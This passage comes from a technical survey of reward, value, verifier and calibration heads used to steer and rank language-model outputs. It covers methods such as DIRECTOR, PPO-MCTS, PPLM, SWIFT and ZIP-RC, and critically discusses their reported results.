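DIRECTOR's lead over PACER was large for safety but negligible for contradictions, at least without label normalisation. A plausible reason is that a single word can often make a reply toxic, which suits a head that scores tokens individually, while contradicting an earlier statement usually takes several words together.

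The safety judge was trained on much the same labelled data as DIRECTOR's own classifier head, so Arora and colleagues also asked people to compare replies to 150 of the toxic prompts. The evaluators considered 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe (71%) and 54 of the base model's (36%). They preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and the base model's 17 times, with 66 ties. People were stricter than the safety judge, but the gap they found between the two models was at least as large.

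Some of the safe replies were generic or beside the point. When a user announced that they would stop editing Wikipedia, DIRECTOR's reply thanked them for "the offer" and said it had no time. Raising γ during generation made replies safer but steadily reduced their quality.

The labels can come from a program instead of from people. To reduce repetition, Arora and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 Medium and had a program mark each token that belonged to a repeated phrase. In their best version, the average number of repeated three-token sequences fell from 15.0 to 1.5. The average text also shrank from 51 tokens to 30, but a variant that always wrote 52 tokens still had only 2.1 repeats. A simple rule that blocks repeated three-token sequences left even fewer (0.2), although in the paper's examples it tended to repeat the same content in slightly different words.

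### Value heads left over from reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes already have a scalar value predictor. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training language models with rewards, trains one alongside the model to make the updates less noisy. The predictor estimates the mean value of each prefix, using either the model's own backbone or a separate network. Developers usually discard it when training ends.

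PPO-MCTS keeps this predictor and uses it in Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The search builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current prefix and follows tokens with a high probability under the model or a high average value so far, with a bonus for branches that earlier simulations rarely visited. When it reaches a continuation that is not yet in the tree, it runs the model on that text to get the next-token probabilities and a value. It then averages the value into every branch on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the method chooses the next token based on how many times each branch was visited.

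A scalar head is workable here because the search evaluates one new continuation per simulation, concentrating on promising branches, instead of evaluating every candidate. Even so, 50 simulations can take up to 50 model passes for one token. The search can also improve on the raw predictions. The averages in the tree increasingly come from the better branches, so they include some of the effect of later steering, which a mean value leaves out.

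### A reward head for recommendations

A recent design from outside text generation scores each candidate separately without running the backbone again. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) steer a recommender system for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Every item has an identifier made of several codes, and the system predicts these codes one at a time from the user's history, much as a language model generates text. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial identifiers at each step.

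For each candidate code, a small network combines an embedding of that code with two vectors from the generator's first decoder block and stored vectors for the codes already chosen. Its output r̃ estimates the probability of a response such as a click or a gift to a streamer. The head returns one number per candidate, so scoring another candidate requires only another run of the small network. Unlike DIRECTOR's row of weights, this network can combine the candidate with the context nonlinearly. The reward loss does not update the generator.

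Beam search then ranks candidates by

log P(j) + R(j) / β, where R(j) = log [r̃ / (1 − r̃)],

P(j) is the generator's probability for code j, and β has the same role as λ. Yang and colleagues convert the probability into log-odds to get an unbounded score. This can make the steering much stronger than in DIRECTOR, where the score is the log of the probability. If a prediction rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the candidate's weight grows by a factor of 1.1 under DIRECTOR's rule with γ = 1, but by a factor of 11 under this one with β = 1. Conditioning on success by Bayes' rule uses the probability, not the odds, though the two are nearly equal for rare events. For example, a probability of 0.05 gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

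On three public datasets of Amazon reviews, the method found the right item among its top ten more often than every competing recommender. Its largest relative gain over the next best was 11.5%, for sports products, where the rate rose from 4.44% to 4.95%. On Kuaishou's own data, a head trained on clicks raised the average click reward of the top 604 candidates by 3.2%, compared with 1.0% and 2.0% for two methods that retrain the generator. The hit rate fell from 0.827 to 0.823. A head trained on gifts raised the gift reward by 5.7% but slightly lowered the click reward, so the choice of head determines which reward improves.

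In a two-week test with real users, the click-guided version increased the click rate by 0.39% and viewing time by 0.69% over the existing system. These gains are small, but they come from actual behaviour, so they are stronger evidence than scores from another model. They may not hold for long texts, because an item identifier is short and the head has to predict only a few steps ahead.

### Moving the hidden state

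The second way to steer needs no score for individual tokens. If V(h) is a predicted reward that depends smoothly on the hidden state h, its gradient ∇V(h) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The procedure takes one or more steps of the form

h ← h + α · ∇V(h) / ‖∇V(h)‖,

where α is the length of the step, and then lets the model continue from the new state. One change to h affects the logits of the whole vocabulary.

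Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h = (1, 2), and the language-model head uses them as the logits of tokens A and B. Token A then has a probability of 0.27. If the predicted reward rises fastest in the direction (0.71, −0.71), a step of length 1 that way moves h to (1.71, 1.29) and raises A's probability to 0.60.

A linear reward head, V(h) = v · h + c, has the same gradient, v, for every text. Moving the final hidden state along v therefore adds the same amount to a given token's logit at every position, which amounts to a fixed list of favoured and disfavoured words. To respond to context, the procedure needs a nonlinear head or has to intervene at an earlier layer, so that the remaining layers process the change together with the context.

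The head's predictions are also less reliable after the procedure moves the hidden state. The head was trained on hidden states from real texts, and the new state may be unlike any of them. A higher score can then mean that the text will be better, or only that the procedure has found a state the head scores too highly.

### PPLM and the limits of simple attributes

Dathathri and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in 2019 with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM). The reward comes from a simple attribute classifier, which can be just a list of words on a topic. As Arora and colleagues describe it, gradients from the classifier push the base model's hidden activations towards the desired attribute, which requires forward and backward passes through the model during generation. The base model's weights don't change.

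PPLM did poorly in later comparisons. It produced no valid couplet in Yang and Klein's poetry test, and *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports little better results from tests with 25 short continuations per prompt. The highest toxicity score per prompt averaged 0.520 for PPLM with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.527 for an unsteered 117-million-parameter GPT-2. When the goal was positive sentiment, the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts rose only from 50% to 53%. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 29 to 142.

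Han and colleagues' own method, LM-Steer, needs no gradient steps during generation. They train a matrix M on labelled texts and replace each token's output vector e_z, its row in the language-model head, with e_z + εMe_z, where ε sets the strength. The new logit can be rearranged:

h · (e_z + εMe_z) = (h + εMᵀh) · e_z.

Changing the output vectors is equivalent to moving the hidden state by εMᵀh, a shift that depends on the context. Steering GPT-2 Large this way gave an average highest toxicity score of 0.249. A simpler baseline that learns one fixed adjustment for each token's logit reached 0.270, lower than most of the more elaborate methods compared. Much of the reduction in this test therefore comes from avoiding certain words, and a low toxicity score is weak evidence that a method responds to context.

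### From attribute classifiers to predicted correctness

RE-Control (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the attribute classifier with a value function learned from hidden states, and uses it to guide changes to those states. This function is closer to a true prefix value, but the evidence for the method is not encouraging. Entesari and colleagues mention inferior results, in line with an earlier comparison, and did not test the method themselves, partly because of limited computing resources.

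In *Latent Reward Steering*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to step-by-step reasoning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a small set of features and can convert changes in those features back into changes in the hidden state. It has only 10 features for Open-Reasoner-7B and 5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. A small separate Transformer uses these features to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They train it on the language model's own solutions, labeling every position by whether the final answer is correct.

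During generation, the procedure takes one to four gradient steps on the features, depending on the model and the benchmark. It adds the translated change to the hidden state in the middle of the network, and the later layers process the result. With 10 features, every change is a mixture of 10 fixed directions, but the gradient can produce a different mixture each time. The procedure intervenes only if the predicted probability of a correct answer is below a threshold, usually 0.9, or if the model's top candidate for the previous token had a probability below about 0.72.

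With a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, steering improved Open-Reasoner-7B's accuracy on all six benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.8% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, from 32.3% to 39.4% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and from 46% to 60% on the inequalities of IneqMath. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained between 1.6 and 10 percentage points. When the procedure intervened at every token instead of only some, the smaller model did worse than without steering on five of the six benchmarks.

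Some of these gains were measured on few problems. On each of two sets from the AIME mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 16.7% to 26.7%, which is three more correct answers out of 30. Across 398 matched solutions, steering corrected 17.3% and turned 7.8% from right to wrong. Li and colleagues set the step size separately for each model and benchmark, from 0.1 to 1.4, and accuracy on one AIME set was best at moderate step sizes. If they chose these step sizes using results on the same problems, the gains on new problems would probably be smaller.

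In one corrected solution, the task was to divide nine people among three flavours in strictly decreasing numbers. The unsteered model accepted only the split 5, 3, 1 and wrongly rejected 6, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2. The steered model kept all three and reached the right answer. In another case, with steering, the model reached the correct relation for an inequality but gave an invalid proof, an error that final-answer labels do not penalise.

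The predicted probabilities are also too high to take literally. In a sample of 200 problems, 72% of tokens passed both thresholds, so each had a predicted chance of success of at least 0.9. Yet the reported intervention counts (526 per correct answer, 924 per wrong one and 725 overall) imply that only half the answers were correct. The score can still be useful for ranking, because correct solutions generally scored higher than incorrect ones.

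### Learning a new shift for every prompt

MISVO, the method of Entesari and colleagues that adds a vector to the final hidden state, has no reward head at all. The reward comes from an outside evaluator, such as a reward model or a set of unit tests, which need not be differentiable. The procedure learns a separate vector u_t for each position t in the answer, starting from zero. In each round, it samples K answers with the current vectors and computes

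g_t = (1/K) · Σ_i (R_i − R̄_i) · Wᵀ(e_i − p_i).

Here R_i is the reward of answer i, R̄_i is the average reward of the other answers, W is the matrix of the language-model head, e_i marks the token that answer i has at position t, and p_i contains the token probabilities at that point. An answer that did worse than the others therefore makes its own tokens less probable. The procedure then sets

u_t ← u_t + η · (g_t − λF_t u_t),

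where η is the step size and F_t measures how strongly a shift in each direction changes the token probabilities. The second term pulls u_t back most in the directions that would distort the output most. One limitation of this design is that u_t is tied to a position and not to a text, so two answers that have already diverged still receive the same vector at, say, the fiftieth token.

Entesari and colleagues ran 16 rounds of 16 answers for the two smaller models and 32 rounds of 32 for the two larger ones. They compared the best answer found with the answer chosen by best-of-N, which generated the same number of answers, and with the answer from AISP, another method that searches for shifts to the final hidden state. The first three result columns show the average reward on 500 prompts from a human preference dataset, and the last two show the share of unit tests passed on 120 programming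 problems.

| Base model | Best-of-N, reward | AISP, reward | MISVO, reward | Best-of-N, tests passed | MISVO, tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested |

The preference results are the weaker evidence, because the same 0.6-billion-parameter reward model guided the search and scored the answers. Unit tests are harder to satisfy with text that only looks good. MISVO led by 2 to 4 percentage points on these tests with the two small models and tied with best-of-N on Llama 3, but the tests used for the final score also guided the search.

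The penalty limits drift from the base model. On 100 prompts with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence, summed over the tokens of answers that the unsteered model had written, was 47.5 for MISVO, 162 for the same method without a penalty and 304 for AISP. MISVO's divergence is still about ten times the upper bound for best-of-256, which is about 4.5. The two figures measure drift on different texts, but the gap suggests that MISVO's extra reward comes with a much bigger change in the model's behaviour. Penalising the plain length of the vectors kept the divergence to 0.9, but the average reward was 8.39, below the 8.89 that best-of-256 reached on the same prompts.

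## How can a model score its own finished or half-finished answers?

Scoring an answer is less demanding for a head than steering each token, because best-of-N or a weighted vote needs only one number per answer. Designs differ in which hidden states the head takes as input and whether it predicts anything besides the reward.

### One score from the last hidden state

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, add a reward head to a small language model so that it can rank candidate answers without a second model. Their design, Direct Preference Heads, takes the last layer's hidden state h at the answer's final token and computes

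r = f(h) · w,

where w is a learned vector and f is a pooling function that can transform the hidden state first. In the simplest version f leaves h unchanged, and the head has only 1,536 parameters. The other versions pass h through a single layer (2.4 million parameters) or a wider feed-forward block (19 million). The base model has 551 million parameters.

The training data are pairs of a preferred answer, with reward r₊, and a rejected one, with reward r₋. The separable loss treats each answer as a classification problem of its own:

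−(1 − ε) log σ(r₊) − ε log σ(−r₊) − (1 − ε) log σ(−r₋) − ε log σ(r₋).

The contrastive loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

−(1 − ε) log σ(r₊ − r₋) − ε log σ(r₋ − r₊).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a share ε of its weight on the opposite preference, to allow for some wrong labels. With ε = 0, both losses would keep falling as the rewards moved further apart. With ε = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the separable loss is lowest when r₊ is log 9, or about 2.2, and r₋ is −log 9. The contrastive loss is lowest when r₊ exceeds r₋ by log 9, whatever their individual values, so only the separable score has a meaningful zero.

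In shorter trial runs, the separable loss did better on language understanding and reading comprehension, and the contrastive loss did better on sentence completion. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suspect that the separable loss did worse on sentence completion because it trains the head to score all but one ending below zero, even though several are often plausible. Head size mattered little. With the separable loss, the 1,536-parameter head scored 75.1 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, and the 19-million-parameter head scored 75.2.

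The main experiment used the largest head and the separable loss. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović first fine-tuned the model on the tasks, then trained the head and the backbone together. In this second stage, they added a variant of DPO as a second objective and penalized changes to the weights. The trained model can choose an answer either by its average token log-probability or by the head's reward. The last two columns below come from the same weights, so the difference between them is due to the head alone.

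| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model, by token probability | After joint training, by token probability | After joint training, by reward head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 68.2 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT4All suite (commonsense) | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

Joint training accounts for more of the improvement than the head does. The head's gain on the commonsense suite is also uneven. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking the best continuation of a short passage, rose from 44.8% to 59.4%. The average gain over the other six tests was 1.3 points, and accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 72.4% to 68.8%.

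Each question in these benchmarks comes with a fixed set of answers, and the head picks one, so the model doesn't have to write its own. Many of the training pairs had the same form, with the correct option preferred and a random wrong option rejected. The results show that the head can recognise the right option in familiar kinds of question. Best-of-N is probably harder, because the wrong candidates are then plausible enough for the model itself to have generated them. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović propose using the head for best-of-N, but these benchmarks don't test that.

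They also trained heads on four frozen Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 or 1.8 billion parameters. On GLUE, the head beat token probabilities for all four models, by 12 points for the 1.8-billion-parameter base version. It did worse than token probabilities for all four on RACE, where that same base model scored 46.6% with the head and 68.1% without it. Either the last hidden state of an unmodified model lacks some of the information needed for reading comprehension, or the head needed longer training to use it.

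### A score from every layer and every token

The last layer's final hidden state is only a small part of what the backbone computes. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of correctness in the other hidden states too. They had Llama-3.1-8B solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and averaged each layer's hidden states over all the tokens of a solution. A linear classifier predicted from one layer's average whether the solution was correct. It was right about 80% of the time at every layer, while the model itself solves roughly half of these problems.

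Their reward head, SWIFT, is also linear. For each token t, it joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector h_t and computes two numbers:

g_t = σ(w_g · h_t + b_g) and r_t = w_r · h_t + b_r.

The reward r_t is the token's own score, and the gate g_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much that score counts. The score of the answer is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t · r_t / Σ g_t.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with rewards of 4, −2 and −2. Their plain average is 0, but with gates of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 the score is 3.4, because the first token gets 90% of the weight. Dividing by the sum of the gates keeps long answers from scoring higher just because they have more tokens. On MATH, removing the gates lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 54.8%.

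Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and an embedding layer, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, so h_t has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers. The head has two weight vectors of that length, or 270,336 weights, plus two biases, while the separate reward models in the comparison have between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. A version of the head that used only four layers, with about 33,000 parameters, averaged 74.5% on three mathematical datasets and the full version averaged 74.6%, so the layers carry much the same information about correctness.

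In Guo and colleagues' printed examples, tokens in or near the final answer often have the largest influence. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about a cubic equation incorrectly, the product of gate and reward was −18.6 at the marker that ends the reply, far lower than at any other token. The formula can also score an unfinished answer, since the two sums need only the tokens written so far. But the training labels apply to the score of the complete answer, and a head that relies on the last few tokens would probably be less reliable on a half-finished one.

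### Was SWIFT's comparison fair?

For each dataset and language model, Guo and colleagues trained a SWIFT head on 6,000 questions with eight of the model's own answers to each. They tested best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 on 500 other questions. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and the results below are averages over the three models and three values of N.

| Dataset | EurusRM-7B as released | EurusRM-7B fine-tuned | Best of five other reward models | SWIFT |
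|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0 | 51.1 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 46.5 | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 50.8 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 73.8 | 77.8 | 71.8 | 80.8 |

A single answer without selection was right 45.7% of the time on MATH and 71.0% on GSM8K. With Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT raised MATH accuracy from 47.2% for one answer to 62.6% for best-of-64. The strongest separate reward model in that test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 53.4%.

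The comparison favours SWIFT because its training data came from the same datasets and the same language models as the test answers. Six of its seven competitors were reward models used as released. Their developers had trained all six on reasoning and code, and four of them on MATH and GSM8K. Only the seventh, a fine-tuned version of EurusRM-7B, was trained on the same questions and answers as SWIFT. Fine-tuning shrank SWIFT's lead over EurusRM-7B from 26.3 points to 4.9 on AQuA-RAT, from 20.9 to 8.0 on code comprehension, and from 4.2 to 0.6 on GSM8K. Much of SWIFT's advantage over EurusRM-7B on those datasets therefore came from matched training data. The remaining gap on GSM8K is three questions in 500, and with Llama-3.1-8B the fine-tuned reward model was ahead at best-of-16 and best-of-64.

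On MATH, by contrast, fine-tuning hardly changed EurusRM-7B, and SWIFT kept a lead of more than six points. EurusRM-7B's original training had already included MATH problems, which may have left little to gain. The fine-tuning was also light, and a more thorough effort might have narrowed the gap. To save computing resources, Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small additions to them, and they chose a very small setting. This comparison includes only reward models, so it doesn't show whether a majority vote over the same answers, which needs no scorer, would have done as well.

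SWIFT also appears to catch different errors than text-based reward models do. When Guo and colleagues combined the two scores, accuracy improved further on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, though not noticeably on MATH. A version of SWIFT that used only the model's logits averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best separate reward model. This version is useful for commercial models whose providers release some logits but no hidden states.

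### Predicting reward and length together

Best-of-N finishes every answer, even hopeless or very long ones. Scoring unfinished answers could save some of that work, but the decision to stop should also depend on how much of the answer remains. An answer with a modest chance of success may be worth finishing if it needs only 50 more tokens, but not if it needs 20,000. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ZIP-RC, a method that predicts the final reward and the remaining length together at every token.

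Vocabularies usually include reserved tokens, spare entries that never appear in text. The language-model head computes a logit for each one anyway. ZIP-RC assigns each reserved token it uses to one cell of a grid, with ranges of reward along one side and ranges of remaining length along the other. An eight-by-eight grid would take 64 reserved tokens. The length ranges grow as powers of two, which keeps the grid small even for answers of up to 32,000 tokens. A softmax over only these tokens' logits gives the probability of each cell. The generation procedure excludes the reserved tokens before sampling, so they never appear in the answer.

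For training, Manvi and colleagues had the model write about 100,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They labeled every prefix of a solution with the cell that contains the finished solution's reward and the number of tokens still to come. The loss is the negative log-probability of that cell, plus a KL penalty to preserve the model's next-token predictions.

The reward in these labels is a trained verifier's estimate of the probability that the finished answer is correct, rather than whether it actually was correct. Suppose half of all finished answers are correct. If the verifier can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, its estimates are near 1 for half the answers and near 0 for the rest, and choosing the higher-scoring of two samples gives a correct answer 75% of the time. If it can't, every estimate is 0.5 and a second sample adds nothing. Right-or-wrong labels would look the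 same in both cases, but the distribution of estimates shows whether another sample would help.

### Deciding which answers to continue

ZIP-RC uses the predictions to weigh the expected benefit of a set of candidates against their cost. For candidates with final values Z_i and remaining lengths L_i, the utility is

E[max Z_i] − β · (α · Σ E[L_i] + (1 − α) · E[max L_i]).

The first term is the expected value of the best candidate, since only that one is returned. The sum of the lengths measures computation. The maximum length measures latency, because candidates written in parallel aren't all finished until the longest one is. The parameter α sets the balance between computation and latency, and β sets the weight of both relative to reward. Manvi and colleagues rescale β by the typical answer length for each prompt, so at β = 0.01 the penalty for a single answer of typical length equals one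 percentage point of expected correctness.

Both maxima are easy to calculate if the candidates are independent, because the probability that the largest of several values is at most v is then the product of the probabilities that each one is at most v.

So far, separate predictions of reward and length would be enough. The joint distribution becomes necessary when the procedure plans to abandon candidates that run too long. Suppose half of all continuations end after 1,000 tokens and half after 9,000, and half of all continuations are correct. There are many ways in which these facts can fit together, and two extreme ones show what is at stake:

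| With four samples | Correct answers are the short ones | Correct answers are the long ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer, no limit | 94% | 94% |
| Chance of a correct answer, limit of 1,000 tokens | 94% | 0% |
| Expected longest run, no limit | 8,500 tokens | 8,500 tokens |
| Longest run, limit of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |

In the first case, the limit cuts the expected total from 20,000 tokens to 4,000 and doesn't lower the expected reward. In the second case, it lowers the reward severely. The separate distributions of reward and length are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those distributions can't tell the cases apart. ZIP-RC handles a limit by moving all the probability in cells beyond it to a single cell with the lowest reward and a length equal to the limit, then recalculating the utility. Manvi and colleagues note that longer reasoning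 tends to be wrong more often, so it often makes sense to bet on an answer that finishes early.

At fixed intervals during generation, the procedure chooses which unfinished answers to continue, how many new ones to start from the prompt, and what shared length limit to plan for. It picks the combination with the highest utility, and can change the limit at the next decision. Manvi and colleagues prove that replanning in this way does at least as well as any plan fixed in advance. The proof assumes exact utilities, but the real procedure uses predicted distributions and examines only a small part of the possible choices.

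Those predictions are informative but rough. Manvi and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem and compared the observed distribution of reward and length with the one predicted before the first token. For Qwen3-1.7B, the total variation distance was 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. This means 46% of the predicted probability would have to move to other cells to match the observed distribution. The distance may overstate the error, because a move to a neighbouring cell counts as much as a move across the grid. At the end of an answer, Qwen3-1.7B's predicted reward classified 88% of answers correctly and caught 82% of the wrong ones. LFM2-1.2B, a small mathematical model from Liquid AI, classified 87% correctly but caught only 69% of its wrong answers.

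### What ZIP-RC gained, and at what matched cost

Manvi and colleagues compared ZIP-RC with other ways of choosing among parallel answers on AIME 2024 and on three easier collections of problems. They adjusted the number of samples so that each method had about the same generation cost. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows:

| Method | Samples | Cost | AIME 2024 | All four sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
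| ZIP-RC | up to 8 | 1.43 | 65.8 | 92.2 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 1.40 | 53.1 | 91.0 |
| Majority vote, answers cut at 8,000 tokens | 4 | 1.46 | 25.1 | 88.0 |
| Vote weighted by an external reward model | 2 | 1.43 | 54.7 | 91.0 |
| Vote weighted by trained self-evaluation | 3 | 1.40 | 59.4 | 91.6 |
| Stopping answers with low predicted reward | 8 at the start | 1.33 | 43.3 | 88.9 |

The last row uses ZIP-RC's predictions to drop any answer whose expected reward falls below 0.4. This cutoff rule did much worse than the full method and worse than majority voting, so on this model the gain came from weighing reward against length, not from the reward prediction alone. With LFM2-1.2B, the cutoff rule came much closer to ZIP-RC on AIME 2024, scoring 57.5% against 60.9%, while majority voting scored 49.6%. With the smallest model, which has 350 million parameters, ZIP-RC scored 38.8% and majority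 voting 26.9%.

In this comparison, Manvi and colleagues define cost as 0.1 times the computation plus 0.9 times the latency, each relative to writing a single answer. A majority vote over three full answers has a cost of 1.40, of which 0.3 comes from computation and the rest from latency. ZIP-RC has a cost of 1.43. If its longest run took as long as a typical single answer, latency would contribute 0.9, leaving room for the computation of about five answers. Matching methods on this cost therefore mostly matches their latency, and ZIP-RC may have used considerably more computation than its competitors. When the cost counted only computation, ZIP-RC still did better than majority voting at the same cost.

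The weights particularly disadvantage the external reward model. It has to reread every answer, which roughly doubles the computation, so it could choose between only two candidates while ZIP-RC had up to eight. With eight candidates, its computation alone would have come to at least 1.6. Unlike most of SWIFT's competitors, this reward model was trained on the same labelled answers as the built-in predictor. The table is a fair guide to what to do under a tight time limit, but it doesn't show which scorer would judge the same eight answers better.

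ZIP-RC's advantage is also much smaller where the base model is already reliable. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 92.2% with ZIP-RC and 91.2% with majority voting. Like best-of-N, ZIP-RC depends on samples that differ, because extra candidates that repeat the same mistake use more compute without improving the best answer.

### Training one model to solve and to verify

A model can also judge an answer through its ordinary language-model head. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, append the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." to a finished solution and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Without training, this kind of self-assessment is poor. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, however, already produces large numbers of solutions with a label of right or wrong, and popular algorithms such as GRPO no longer use them to train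 a value predictor. GRPO judges each answer against the average of several answers to the same prompt instead. Sareen and colleagues use the labelled solutions to train the same model as a verifier, by maximising

reinforcement-learning objective + c · average log-probability of the correct verdict.

They balance the right and wrong solutions in each batch, so that the model can't do well by always answering "Yes".

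Sareen and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With 512 samples per problem, votes weighted by the trained verifier were 4% more accurate on MATH-500 than votes weighted by the same kind of model without verification training. The trained verifier could match that model's accuracy with as little as 1/32 of the computation. On physics questions from GPQA, a subject outside the training data, the improvement was more than 10%. They found similar benefits for a 7-billion-parameter model.

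One experiment by Sareen and colleagues counts against built-in heads. They replaced the Yes-or-No question with a separate verification head on the same model, trained either to classify solutions or to predict their reward. Both versions solved fewer problems and judged solutions less accurately. A likely reason is that the language-model head already links "Yes" and "No" to relevant features from pretraining, while a new head starts untrained and sends large, poorly directed updates into the backbone. The experiment doesn't cover heads like SWIFT, which read every layer and don't update the backbone. Sareen and colleagues also tried PPO's value predictor as a verifier. It worked less well than their method. Averaging its values over the whole solution gave a better score than using only the value at the last token, which fits SWIFT's use of every token.

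Solving problems and verifying answers use the same parameters, so training a model to do one can make it worse at the other. With GRPO, raising the weight c increased verification accuracy from about 50% (chance) to about 80%, but the share of problems solved in one attempt fell from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, verification improved by the same amount, and problem-solving was best at a weight of 1. The effect of adding a verifier on problem-solving therefore depends heavily on the training algorithm and on c.

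Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, remove the second prompt. Their score comes from the logits at the end of the answer, where the model would normally write nothing more:

score = β · (log p(z) − c₀),

where z is a fixed unused token, p(z) is its predicted probability as the next token, and c₀ is its average log-probability before training. The formula comes from the tilted distribution. If developers rewarded the model for writing z after correct answers, with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal log-probability of z would exceed its original value by the reward divided by β, minus a normalising term. The original probability of an unused token is below e^(−20), so small that the normalising term practically vanishes. Training can then skip the reinforcement learning and use squared error to pull the score towards 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

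If c₀ is −20 and β is 0.1, a score of 1 requires a log-probability of −10, or a probability of about 0.00005. Every score in the range therefore corresponds to a probability so low that the model almost never writes the token. ZIP-RC uses the same spare capacity for a grid of outcomes at every token, while LaSeR produces one number when the answer is complete. Yang and colleagues argue that verification with a second prompt doubles the computation for each sample. That is true of a verifier that writes out its reasoning, but less so of a Yes-or-No score, which needs only a short instruction and one prediction if the system has stored its results for the answer.

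Written judgements may still be worthwhile during training, because learning to verify can improve problem-solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own solutions to problems, with no reward for solving them. They collected eight solutions per problem, discarded problems with no correct solution, and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. For comparison, they trained the same models the usual way, by rewarding correct solutions. The first four result columns are averages over six mathematical benchmarks, and the last three show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

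| Model size | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to verify | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to verify | Judgements correct, untrained | Judgements correct, trained to solve | Judgements correct, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
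| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained to verify solved about as many problems as the others and wrote much shorter answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify helps a model solve problems, but not the reverse. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points in verification from learning to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to verify.

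## What does a calibration head add, and how can it steer?

A calibration head predicts the probability that an answer is correct. Developers train it so that this probability matches how often such answers are right, whereas the correctness scores in the previous section mostly served to rank answers.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by predicted confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

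ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is an example with 100 answers and two bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. This head is overconfident in the high bin and underconfident in the low one, but ECE uses absolute values, so the two errors don't cancel.

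A low ECE doesn't make a head useful. In the example, 61 of the 100 answers are correct, so a head that gave every answer a confidence of 0.61 would have an ECE of zero without separating correct answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. If all answers in a bin share its average confidence, the Brier score is 0.226 for the original head and 0.238 for the constant one. Correcting the original head's outputs to 0.75 and 0.40 would lower its score to 0.209.

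### When a correct ranking is enough

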